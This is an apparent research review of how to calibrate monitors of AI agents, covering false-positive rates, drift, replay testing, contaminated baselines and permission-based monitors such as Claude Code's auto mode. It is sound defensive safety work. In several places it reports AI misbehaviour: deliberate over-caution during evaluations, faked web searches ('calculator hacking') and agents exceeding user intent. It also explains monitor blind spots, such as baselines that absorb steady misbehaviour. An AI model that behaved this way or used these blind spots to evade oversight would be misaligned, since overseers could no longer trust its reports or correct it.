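The baseline consists of 171 genuine models, each of which answered 196 questions. The researchers flag any model that scores below the 10th percentile of this group, which sets the false-positive rate at 10%, or about 17 of the genuine models. This rate is a share of models, not of runs or prompts.

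The method was tested on models that were told they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious. It detected 90% of cases in which a model was cautious about only one category of harm, and 97% of cases in which a particular phrase triggered the caution. It detected only 35% of cases in which a model was cautious on every question, because uniform caution looks like the normal behavior of a stricter model. A second test, which compared each model's estimated ability with its own earlier estimate, detected 84% of those cases. Data from a population of models can therefore replace some of a model's own history, but not all of it.

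The 10% rate is also uncertain. If the 171 models were a random sample of independent models, the true rate for new ones could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. But they are not independent, because many come from the same developers. The full collection of 192, for example, includes 36 of Alibaba's Qwen models. The same genuine models also helped set both the question difficulties and the cutoff. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem, since it tests its thresholds on the same 14 models used to derive them, and calls for calibration on an independent set.

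Such a population probably also becomes outdated. This one ranges from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a future model may differ from all of them. If new models refuse nearly every harmful request, most questions will no longer distinguish between them, and the score will depend on a handful of unusual answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their shortened tests may not stay informative for future models. They checked the tests on randomly chosen models left out of the calibration, but that sample mixed old and new models, so the check can't show whether the tests become less informative over time. The existing models can also change, as one hosted model's answers differed markedly after two months.

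Researchers could test for aging by setting the cutoff on models released before a certain date and counting how many later ones it flags. Adding new models would keep the population current, if someone could establish that they were behaving honestly. A stricter cutoff would also need a larger population, because the study collected fewer than the 299 models required for a 1% target with 95% confidence.

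## Evidence from models followed over time and in real use

In the experiments so far, researchers made the change themselves and knew when it happened. The operator of a deployed model, however, often has to detect a change from a stream of measurements. The usual method treats an early part of the stream as normal and raises an alarm when later measurements differ from it. This can't work properly if the change begins before the early part ends.

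### A decline that began at the first turn

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three language models each hold 30 conversations of 100 turns. In every turn the user reported some events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question with one correct answer. In 12 of each model's conversations the questions stayed about equally hard, and in the other 18 the difficulty changed at set points. The study measures the quality of answers rather than suspicion, but someone could use the study's detectors to watch suspicion scores for drift.

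The models got worse even in the 12 steady conversations, which were supposed to define normal behavior and whose questions never became harder. Across all conversations, accuracy was about 60% in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. Şenol wanted thresholds that raised a false alarm in at most 5% of steady conversations, but most ways of monitoring accuracy had no such threshold. Detectors based on other measures of quality caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

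Some of those other measures improved as performance got worse. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated replies to the same prompt rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that no longer tracks the state of the warehouse correctly can still give nearly the same wrong answer each time.

Şenol then replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state at each turn. This removed the early decline and left the scheduled changes as the only drift. Rules developed on GPT-4o-mini still did poorly when Şenol applied them unchanged to the other two models. A rule based on accuracy detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A rule based on the logical coherence of replies raised an alarm in 11 of these Llama conversations and 16 of the Gemma ones, but also in 6 of Llama's 12 conversations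 without a scheduled change and 3 of Gemma's. On Llama, the coherence rule was therefore nearly as likely to raise an alarm without a change (50%) as with one (61%).

Part of the problem is too little data. There were only 12 steady conversations, and a 5% target requires 19 even for a guarantee that holds only on average. A single conversation also contains little information. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a detector averages its accuracy over the last 20 answers. Şenol calculates that a single check with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch a drop 80% of the time only if accuracy fell by at least 24 percentage points. Checking at each of 67 turns raises this to 38 points, because each check must then use a stricter threshold. The scheduled changes were only 10 to 30 points. Pooling 18 conversations lowers the two figures to 5 and 9 points, but an operator then can't tell which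 conversation was affected.

The models in this study are old and fairly weak. Şenol considered a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, but it answered even the hard questions too well to be useful in the test. Current models might not decline so early on these tasks, but a baseline collected during any decline would have the same defect.

### False alarms of drift

A badly calibrated detector can also flag drift where there is none. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulated a monitor that represents an agent's written reasoning in each run as a list of 128 numbers. The monitor averages these lists over 500 baseline runs and over the latest 100 runs, then measures the distance between the two averages.

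The operator needs to know how large that distance gets by chance. A common shortcut is to split the 500 baseline runs into random halves many times and record the distance between the halves each time. A threshold at the 95th percentile of these distances should flag an unchanged agent 5% of the time, but in the simulation it flagged one about 90% of the time.

The shortcut fails because it compares samples of the wrong size. Averages of small samples vary more than averages of large ones. The monitor's distance behaves roughly like a squared difference, and its expected size for an unchanged agent is proportional to:

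1/n₁ + 1/n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs in the two samples. This comes to 0.008 for two halves of 250 runs each, and 0.012 for 500 baseline runs and 100 recent ones. The real comparison therefore produces distances 50% larger on average, even though nothing has changed.

A 50% difference is enough to raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 90% because each run produces 128 numbers. Chance differences largely average out across that many numbers, so the distance nearly always lands close to its expected value. If the numbers are independent and equally variable, the 95th percentile for the halves is only about 21% above their average distance, and the real comparison exceeds it about 94% of the time, close to the simulated result. If each run produced a single number, the false-alarm rate would rise only to about 11%.

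Narayanan and Nagaraj fixed this by repeatedly drawing one sample of 500 and one of 100 from the baseline runs, to match the real comparison. The monitor then passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven altered ones. The perfect score means little, because the data were randomly generated numbers rather than real reasoning and the alterations were large. In the same simulation, the shortcut also failed in the other direction. For agents with only 50 baseline runs, the halves were much smaller than the real samples. One altered agent's threshold came out more than twice as high as it should have been, and the monitor gave only a mild warning.

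Testing too often causes false alarms as well. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied AI judges that continuously score a product's output. To check whether a judge has changed, a team might compare the judge's recent scores with human ratings and repeat a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every new observation. Li found that this raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing changed. The 5% rate applies to a single test whose timing is fixed in advance, and each further test adds another chance of a false alarm.

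### Repeated tests of the same model

Asking a model the same questions at different times rules out changes in its tasks as the reason its answers changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, does this with questions about whether a model would take opportunities to expand its own resources, accept being stopped or modified, and refuse harmful requests. Another model labels each answer as aligned or not. A fall in the share of aligned answers suggests worse behavior, which differs from baseline drift because a baseline can drift while the model remains honest.

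Kaplan first checked how much the results vary when the model stays the same. Each of 40 model versions answered every question twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers was due to chance. On the questions about self-interest, the difference was typically about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the expected error rate of 5%.

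With 30 distinct questions on a topic, each in six wordings, the smallest shift the method has an 80% chance of detecting is about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and topic. For harmful requests, where it uses 35 questions in a single wording, the smallest detectable shift is about 11 to 23 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A better scoring model would help little, because most of the noise comes from the tested model's own randomness.

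Results for the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, which is as large as the smallest shift the method can detect. Steady results over time under one setting don't establish that a model is unchanged. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its share of aligned answers on self-interest was only 1.2 points lower than that of a version trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it was 30 points lower.

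Kaplan also reviews earlier studies that measured hosted models more than once. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. When they repeated questions to the same version, the answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan points out that none of these studies reports how small a change it could have detected. Kaplan's own experiments used two small open models and did not test updates by a provider, so the smallest change the method can detect in hosted models remains unmeasured.

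### When the judge changes

The scoring model can also drift. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu Zewen (2026) used GPT-4o to judge the answers of another model, which chose among 11 prompting strategies and gradually favored those the judge preferred. Liu measured how much the preferences this model learned on text tasks affected those it later learned on image tasks, with 0 meaning no effect. Eight repetitions in May 2026 gave values between 0.74 and 1.74, but eight in June under the same model name all gave exactly 0.

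Liu infers that OpenAI silently updated GPT-4o. If so, the judge drifted, not the model it was judging. But nobody has confirmed an update, and some of the evidence suggests another cause. Liu reached GPT-4o through a third-party service. When Liu repeated the experiment on June 27 with the same version of GPT-4o through a different service, the effect returned, averaging 1.25 over five repetitions. An exact zero every time is also odd for a procedure that picks strategies at random. This could happen if the judge's verdicts never reached the other model, for example because of a fault at the first service.

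An operator who uses a hosted model as a monitor faces the same risk, whatever the cause. Li tested a known change by replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A test that repeatedly had the judge rescore a fixed set of human-rated items detected the replacement in all 60 trials.

### Monitoring at work

Companies that monitor models in real use have published little about how scores for honest behavior change over time. In December 2026, OpenAI described the limits of monitoring its own models at work. Changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models, and the company notes that monitors may miss misbehavior. Internal use also reflects the habits of OpenAI's researchers, so findings may not apply elsewhere.

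Rare failures may also take a long time to appear. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 100,000, an operator needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The baseline could easily change during that time.

OpenAI adds that blocking an action limits what it can learn about how the model would have behaved without the safeguard. Stricter blocking could also change the distribution of suspicion scores, even if the model behaves as before, because the monitor has fewer steps to score when a safeguard stops a run at its first suspicious step.

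Operators also can't assume that honest runs collected in tests will score like those in real use. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The company was surprised, since one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

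Security teams disagree about how well they can define normal behavior for AI agents. In November 2026, the security company Abnormal AI reported on a survey of 525 security professionals at organizations with more than 1,000 employees. In that survey, 46% said they were not at all effective at establishing what normal agent behavior looks like. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, from Help Net Security, reports that about two in five rated their organizations very or extremely effective, which leaves about one in seven in between.

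In July 2026, Abnormal AI announced a commercial product that sets a behavioral baseline for each AI tool and agent, according to Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats* (2026).

Some of the survey's answers are hard to reconcile. IT Brew reports that 87% of security teams said they had mostly or comprehensively put behavioral baselining into practice, but 43.6% of respondents had difficulty defining normal agent behavior. Only about half kept baselines for AI agents, and only about half for other software accounts, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Respondents may have answered the question about putting baselining into practice with people in mind. But about 72% also said they were better prepared to detect unusual behavior from non-human identities (the accounts that software uses, including agents) than from people.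 If half had no baseline for agents, at least a fifth of respondents must have said this without one. The same is true for other software accounts.

The survey's respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines. The survey collected opinions and did not measure false-positive rates, so it is weak evidence about how well baselines work. One security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. An agent that exists only for one job has no history of its own, so its baseline has to come from other agents.

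### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when a score reaches a threshold. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They used the same threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

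| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the number of alerts stayed between 863 and 983 a day. Three weeks after the first cases, the daily number was 43% higher than three weeks before them, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that they were getting too many.

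Wong and colleagues say that canceled elective surgeries and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share of patients with alerts, but cancellations alone are not enough. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14% and left the number of alerts at 953 a day. The 410 additional daily alerts must have come from patients who were sicker, whose illness resembled sepsis in the model's input data, or both.

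Whether a higher threshold would have helped depends on which explanation is right. It would have spared the nurses some useless alerts if COVID-19 merely resembled sepsis, but it would have suppressed alerts for people who needed help if the patients really were deteriorating. More than a quarter of hospitalized COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their counts can't show which explanation is correct.

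In 2021, Wong and colleagues wrote that sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes. But *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. This result is an association, and it applies to alert systems in general rather than Epic's in particular.

False alarms are still common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluated a model on nearly 32,000 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.86, but at the chosen threshold it raised about six false alerts for every true one and missed 38% of the sepsis cases. Neither study shows whether the extra alerts in the spring of 2020 were correct.

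### When nobody knows which runs were honest

Hospital researchers can find out afterwards which patients had sepsis, as the 2026 evaluation did by applying a standard clinical definition to patients' records. No comparable test exists for a hidden aim in an AI model, so an operator has scores, flags and reviewers' opinions but no confirmed list of honest runs.

The operator may still be able to estimate the false-positive rate. If misbehavior is rare, nearly all runs are honest, so the rate is roughly false alarms divided by total runs. This assumes that reviewers can tell which flags are false. The detection rate is much harder to estimate because it depends on how many misbehaving runs the monitor missed, and scores alone can't show whether misbehavior or honest work has changed.

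Reviewers who read a random sample of runs can easily miss rare misbehavior. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs involve misbehavior. Reviewers who read 300 random runs would miss all ten about 74% of the time. Finding none would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a misbehavior rate above 1%, which is ten times the true rate. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000 runs without finding a bad one. Even then, the result would cover only misbehavior that reviewers can recognize.

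If a model has misbehaved at a steady rate since its first day in use, monitoring it for longer doesn't help a drift detector catch the misbehavior. The model's early runs would form the baseline, and its later runs would match them.

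## Ways to keep the comparison valid

### Frozen, rolling and per-task baselines

An operator can estimate the baseline once, store the runs and the threshold, and leave both alone until a planned review. This frozen baseline is easy to audit because anyone with the stored runs can recompute the threshold. It also applies the same standard to runs six months apart. It suits an agent that keeps doing the same narrow job with the same model and tools, since a change in any of these makes the baseline out of date.

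A rolling baseline uses only recent runs, say the last 10,000, so new kinds of work enter it automatically. This works if nearly all recent runs are honest. If misconduct gradually becomes more common, that assumption fails, because each high-scoring bad run in the window helps raise the threshold for later ones. In the earlier bell-curve example, honest scores center on 0 and misbehaving scores on 3. A threshold that flags the top 1% of recent runs catches 75% of misbehaving runs while they are very rare, 63% once they make up 1% of the window, and only 20% once they make up 5%. The monitor still flags 1% of all runs, so reviewers' workload doesn't change.

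Keeping a frozen baseline next to the rolling one makes drift easier to notice. In the example, the rolling threshold climbs from 2.33 to 3.85 while the frozen one doesn't change. The operator can't tell from the gap whether honest work or misbehavior caused the climb, but the gap is a reason to start reading runs.

Using a separate baseline for each task or tool removes the effect of task mix. If an agent both edits documents and rotates passwords, the monitor compares password runs only with other password runs, and a month with more password rotations doesn't change the threshold for either task. With separate baselines, DonkeyRail, which flagged most quotations and no acknowledgments, would at least have compared quotations with other quotations.

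Setting a separate threshold for each task type takes more honest runs, because each type needs its own sample. Meeting a 1% false-positive target with 95% confidence takes at least 299 honest runs, so 20 task types take at least 5,980. That confidence applies to each task type separately, and the chance that at least one of the 20 thresholds misses its target is about 64%. Having 95% confidence in all 20 at once takes about 600 runs per task type, or 12,000 in total. Grouping runs by available tools increases the number of groups even faster. Five tools that can each be on or off form 32 combinations, which need at least 9,568 runs.

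With only 299 runs for a task, the threshold has to be the highest honest score among them. In the bell-curve example, this threshold catches about 55% of misbehaving runs on average, compared with 75% for a threshold set at the true 1% point. An operator with few runs per task could subtract each task's average score and pool the results, which works if tasks differ only in their averages. If one task's scores also vary more than the others', that task will produce most of the false alarms. Weighted p-values also use the whole sample, but they correct the overall false-alarm rate, not the rate for each task.

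### Replaying the same conversations

The task mix also stays constant if the old and new models continue from the same contexts, which OpenAI suggests as a way to make models easier to compare. OpenAI introduced the method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report the full results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

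The researchers pick a random user message from a conversation with a deployed model and delete everything after it. A candidate model then writes the next reply, and a grader model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

They wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, so they didn't measure suspicion scores for honest replies. But an operator could run one monitor over both models' replies to the same conversations. Because the users' requests are identical, any systematic difference in scores would come from the models or from flaws in the replay.

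An operator can measure the flaws by replaying a deployed model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its behavior in real use. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 and found that the replay environment caused most of their largest errors. The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay of GPT-5.2's conversations predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that differed from the production system, and they have since fixed the difference.

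The median forecast across all releases was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as replay. Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Replay is therefore most useful after a release that changes behavior a lot, which is also when an old baseline is least reliable.

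The replayed conversations can become outdated. In the typical category, misbehavior rates varied more while one model was in use than between that model and its successor. Changes to the developer's standing instructions may explain part of this variation, but it is still a reason to replay recent conversations rather than year-old ones.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools read and change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. The simulator was given the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to pick the real continuation over a simulated one. It wrongly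 picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal to a model that its environment is artificial, which can influence its behavior. Newer models get better at noticing these inconsistencies, so the simulation has to keep improving and its results need to be checked against live use. The original session is also less useful to the simulator if the new model takes a very different path. This seriously limits the method for estimating an honest baseline, because a new estimate is most needed when a new version works differently.

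Replay can't cover work that the old model never did, and Williams and colleagues say their results aren't evidence that replay can handle a sudden expansion in what models can do. In ordinary chats, replay also produces only one new reply, so it can't show how scores build up over a long conversation.

### Thresholds that adapt

A rolling baseline gives every run in its window the same weight. Adaptive conformal methods learn the weights from the scores as they arrive. One such method comes from Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*. It gives each new score a weighted p-value, calculated from past scores. If the weights are right and nothing is wrong, 1% of p-values should be 0.01 or less, 5% should be 0.05 or less, and so on. After every ten scores, the method measures how far recent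 p-values depart from this pattern:

calibration gap = average over all α of | share of p-values at or below α − α |

It then adjusts the weights to reduce the gap. Because each weight depends on how long ago a score occurred, the method can learn a regular cycle. For example, if an agent closes a company's accounts every month, the method might learn to compare this month's closing with earlier ones.

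Martinez Gil and colleagues tested the method on seven collections of time series, so the results aren't direct evidence about AI runs. With one forecasting model supplying the scores, the method's average false-positive rate was 7.7%, compared with 11.1% for a conformal method with a fixed calibration set. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each method its best detection results, so these rates weren't measured at a shared target. The rates also varied much more between collections than between the two methods.

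The method adapts to anomalies as readily as to new work. Martinez Gil and colleagues observe that it detects the start of an anomalous stretch and then quickly adjusts, which they consider an advantage because it reduces repeated alarms. That may suit an engineer who has already gone to check the machine. But if an AI model starts misbehaving and nobody acts on the first alarm, the method will come to treat later misbehavior as normal.

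### A few human labels and many model labels

Human labels can separate misbehavior from a change in honest work, but they are expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few of them with many labels from a model. Suppose an AI reviewer reads 1,000 flagged runs and judges that 30% are misbehavior. People read another 100 flagged runs and find misbehavior in 25%, while the AI reviewer finds it in 32% of the same runs. The AI reviewer was 7 points too high where people checked it, so the corrected estimate is 23%:

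estimate = model's rate on many runs + (human rate − model's rate on the runs people checked)

The correction makes the estimate right on average no matter how poor the AI reviewer is, and a good reviewer makes it more precise. Zhang and colleagues track the average error rate since monitoring began and put a margin around it that stays valid however often someone checks. They raise an alarm when the low end of the margin exceeds the original error rate plus a set tolerance. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, so it avoids the problem Li found with repeated tests.

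One experiment monitored a small language model that answered exam-style questions. Each step provided one true answer and 15 labels from another model. The questions got harder from step 200 on, and the average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500 when it used both the true answers and the model labels, compared with about step 530 when it used only the true answers. With GPT-4.1 supplying the labels, the alarm came at about step 450. Model labels therefore helped, but even the earliest alarm came about 170 steps after the error rate passed the limit, partly because a good early record holds down the average for a long time.

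The guarantee requires some true labels at every step, and people may not have true labels for hidden aims. If human reviewers make mistakes, the method corrects the AI reviewer toward those mistakes. People can miss even obvious danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a dangerous command appeared among routine approval requests, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers rejected it. The testers didn't know the study was about approvals, so reviewers looking for misbehavior would probably do better.

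### When the new model supplies its own baseline

Every method so far relies on runs that are at least mostly honest. This requirement is circular for a new model version, because its baseline has to come from its own runs, and the monitor is supposed to help determine whether those runs are honest. The operator could keep the baseline of an older, trusted model, but the new model may get higher scores for innocent reasons, such as longer reasoning. Replay removes differences in task mix, but it can't show which of the remaining differences are innocent.

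Research on contaminated reference data offers a partial answer. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, study what happens when some of the supposedly normal cases in a calibration set are bad. In simplified notation, they prove that:

false-positive rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F₁)

Here α is the target rate, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of honest and bad runs in the calibration set, and F₁ is the expected share of those bad runs that score at or below the threshold. With a 1% target, the false-positive rate stays below 1% as long as more than 1% of the bad runs score above the threshold, which requires a monitor only slightly better than chance.

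In the bell-curve example with 1% bad runs, F₁ is about 37%, and the false-positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.4%. High-scoring bad runs in the calibration data therefore make the test miss more bad runs later, but they don't cause false alarms. The main risk of calibrating on a new version's own runs is missed misbehavior.

Bashari and colleagues confirmed this pattern on nine datasets. The table shows averages for the six image datasets, where the bad cases were pictures from other collections and the target was 1%. Detection is shown relative to detection with the contaminated calibration set left unchanged.

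| Calibration set | False positives, 1% bad | False positives, 5% bad | Relative detection, 1% bad | Relative detection, 5% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1 | 1 |
| All bad cases removed | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |
| Highest scores removed automatically | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| 50 highest scores checked, bad cases removed | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| 50 random cases checked, only good ones kept | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

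When 5% of the calibration cases were bad, detection was little more than half of what a clean set would have allowed. Automatically removing the highest scores raises detection, but it also removes normal cases that happen to score high, so the threshold falls too far and the false-positive rate exceeds its target. Having people check the 50 highest scores, and removing only the cases they confirmed as bad, recovered most of the lost detection without this problem. In theory, this repair needs a large calibration set, about 5,000 cases for 50 checks at a 1% false-positive target, though it also worked in some experiments that didn't meet this requirement.

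The last row also matters for per-task baselines. Even a perfectly clean baseline detected nothing when it had 50 or fewer cases, because a conformal p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 cases. At a strict target, a large, slightly contaminated baseline can therefore be better than a small clean one.

The protection against false alarms fails if the bad runs in the calibration set mostly score low. If 5% of the runs are bad and none score above the threshold, the formula allows the false-positive rate to rise from 1% to only about 1.05%. If half were bad, it could double to 2%. A worse problem than the extra false alarms is that a monitor that gives misbehavior low scores will miss similar misbehavior whatever baseline it uses. Bashari and colleagues also exclude adversarial cases from their reassuring result, so a reference deserves less trust if the monitored system can influence it.

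Like the earlier guarantees, this one does not protect against drift. And if a new version misbehaves in most of its runs, its own baseline will mainly describe misbehavior.

The operator can reduce the uncertainty by reading the replies that would be flagged under one baseline but not the other. Suppose the operator replays 10,000 conversations and the new model's scores are 0.5 higher than the old model's. The old threshold would flag about 340 replies, and a threshold reset to flag 1% would flag about 100, so about 240 replies would be flagged only under the old threshold. If reviewers read a random 59 of those 240 and find them all honest, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 12 of the 240 are bad. The operator would then have a good reason to reset the threshold, provided the reviewers can recognize misbehavior when they read it.

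### Written permissions instead of a baseline

Perhaps a monitor should check whether the agent had permission for what it did, rather than how unusual the run is. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* supports this view with a short proof. Suppose an agent passes on a customer's contact details. One company's policy allows this and another's forbids it, but the two transcripts are identical. A monitor that reads only the transcript has to treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. The paper includes 64 such pairs. A monitor that ignores the policy and always gives the same answer gets 64 of the 128 cases right, while one that uses the policy gets all 128. These numbers follow from how the pairs were built, so they illustrate the argument rather than test it.

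A baseline of honest runs doesn't settle what an agent is allowed to do. An authorized security test may look alarming next to ordinary work, but a written authorization shows that it is legitimate. Written permissions also stay valid when the mix of tasks changes. People can write them before a new model has produced any runs, which avoids the circularity of judging the model against its own behavior.

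But whatever applies the rules will make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor of this kind for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then decides whether to block an action. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, along with exceptions and guidance on what counts as the user's permission.

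The monitor's fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it would block an action, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Both stages use the same rules and information and differ only in their final instruction. The same written permissions can therefore produce different false-positive rates, so evaluators have to measure the rate on honest work.

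The second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change may not mean to let it overwrite the project's history. The proof about identical transcripts assumes that the policy gives a clear answer, but real permission is often vague.

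The 0.4% is also a rate per action, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm would be higher. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually only leads to a retry, but false alarms would be much more of a burden if each one sent the run to a human reviewer.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study with paid testers. After improvements, it missed 7% of simulated attacks, but the company warns against treating that figure as the miss rate on real traffic. The 0.4% false-positive rate calls for the same caution because it comes from Anthropic's own employees. A company whose staff use different tools or give vaguer instructions would have to measure its own rate.
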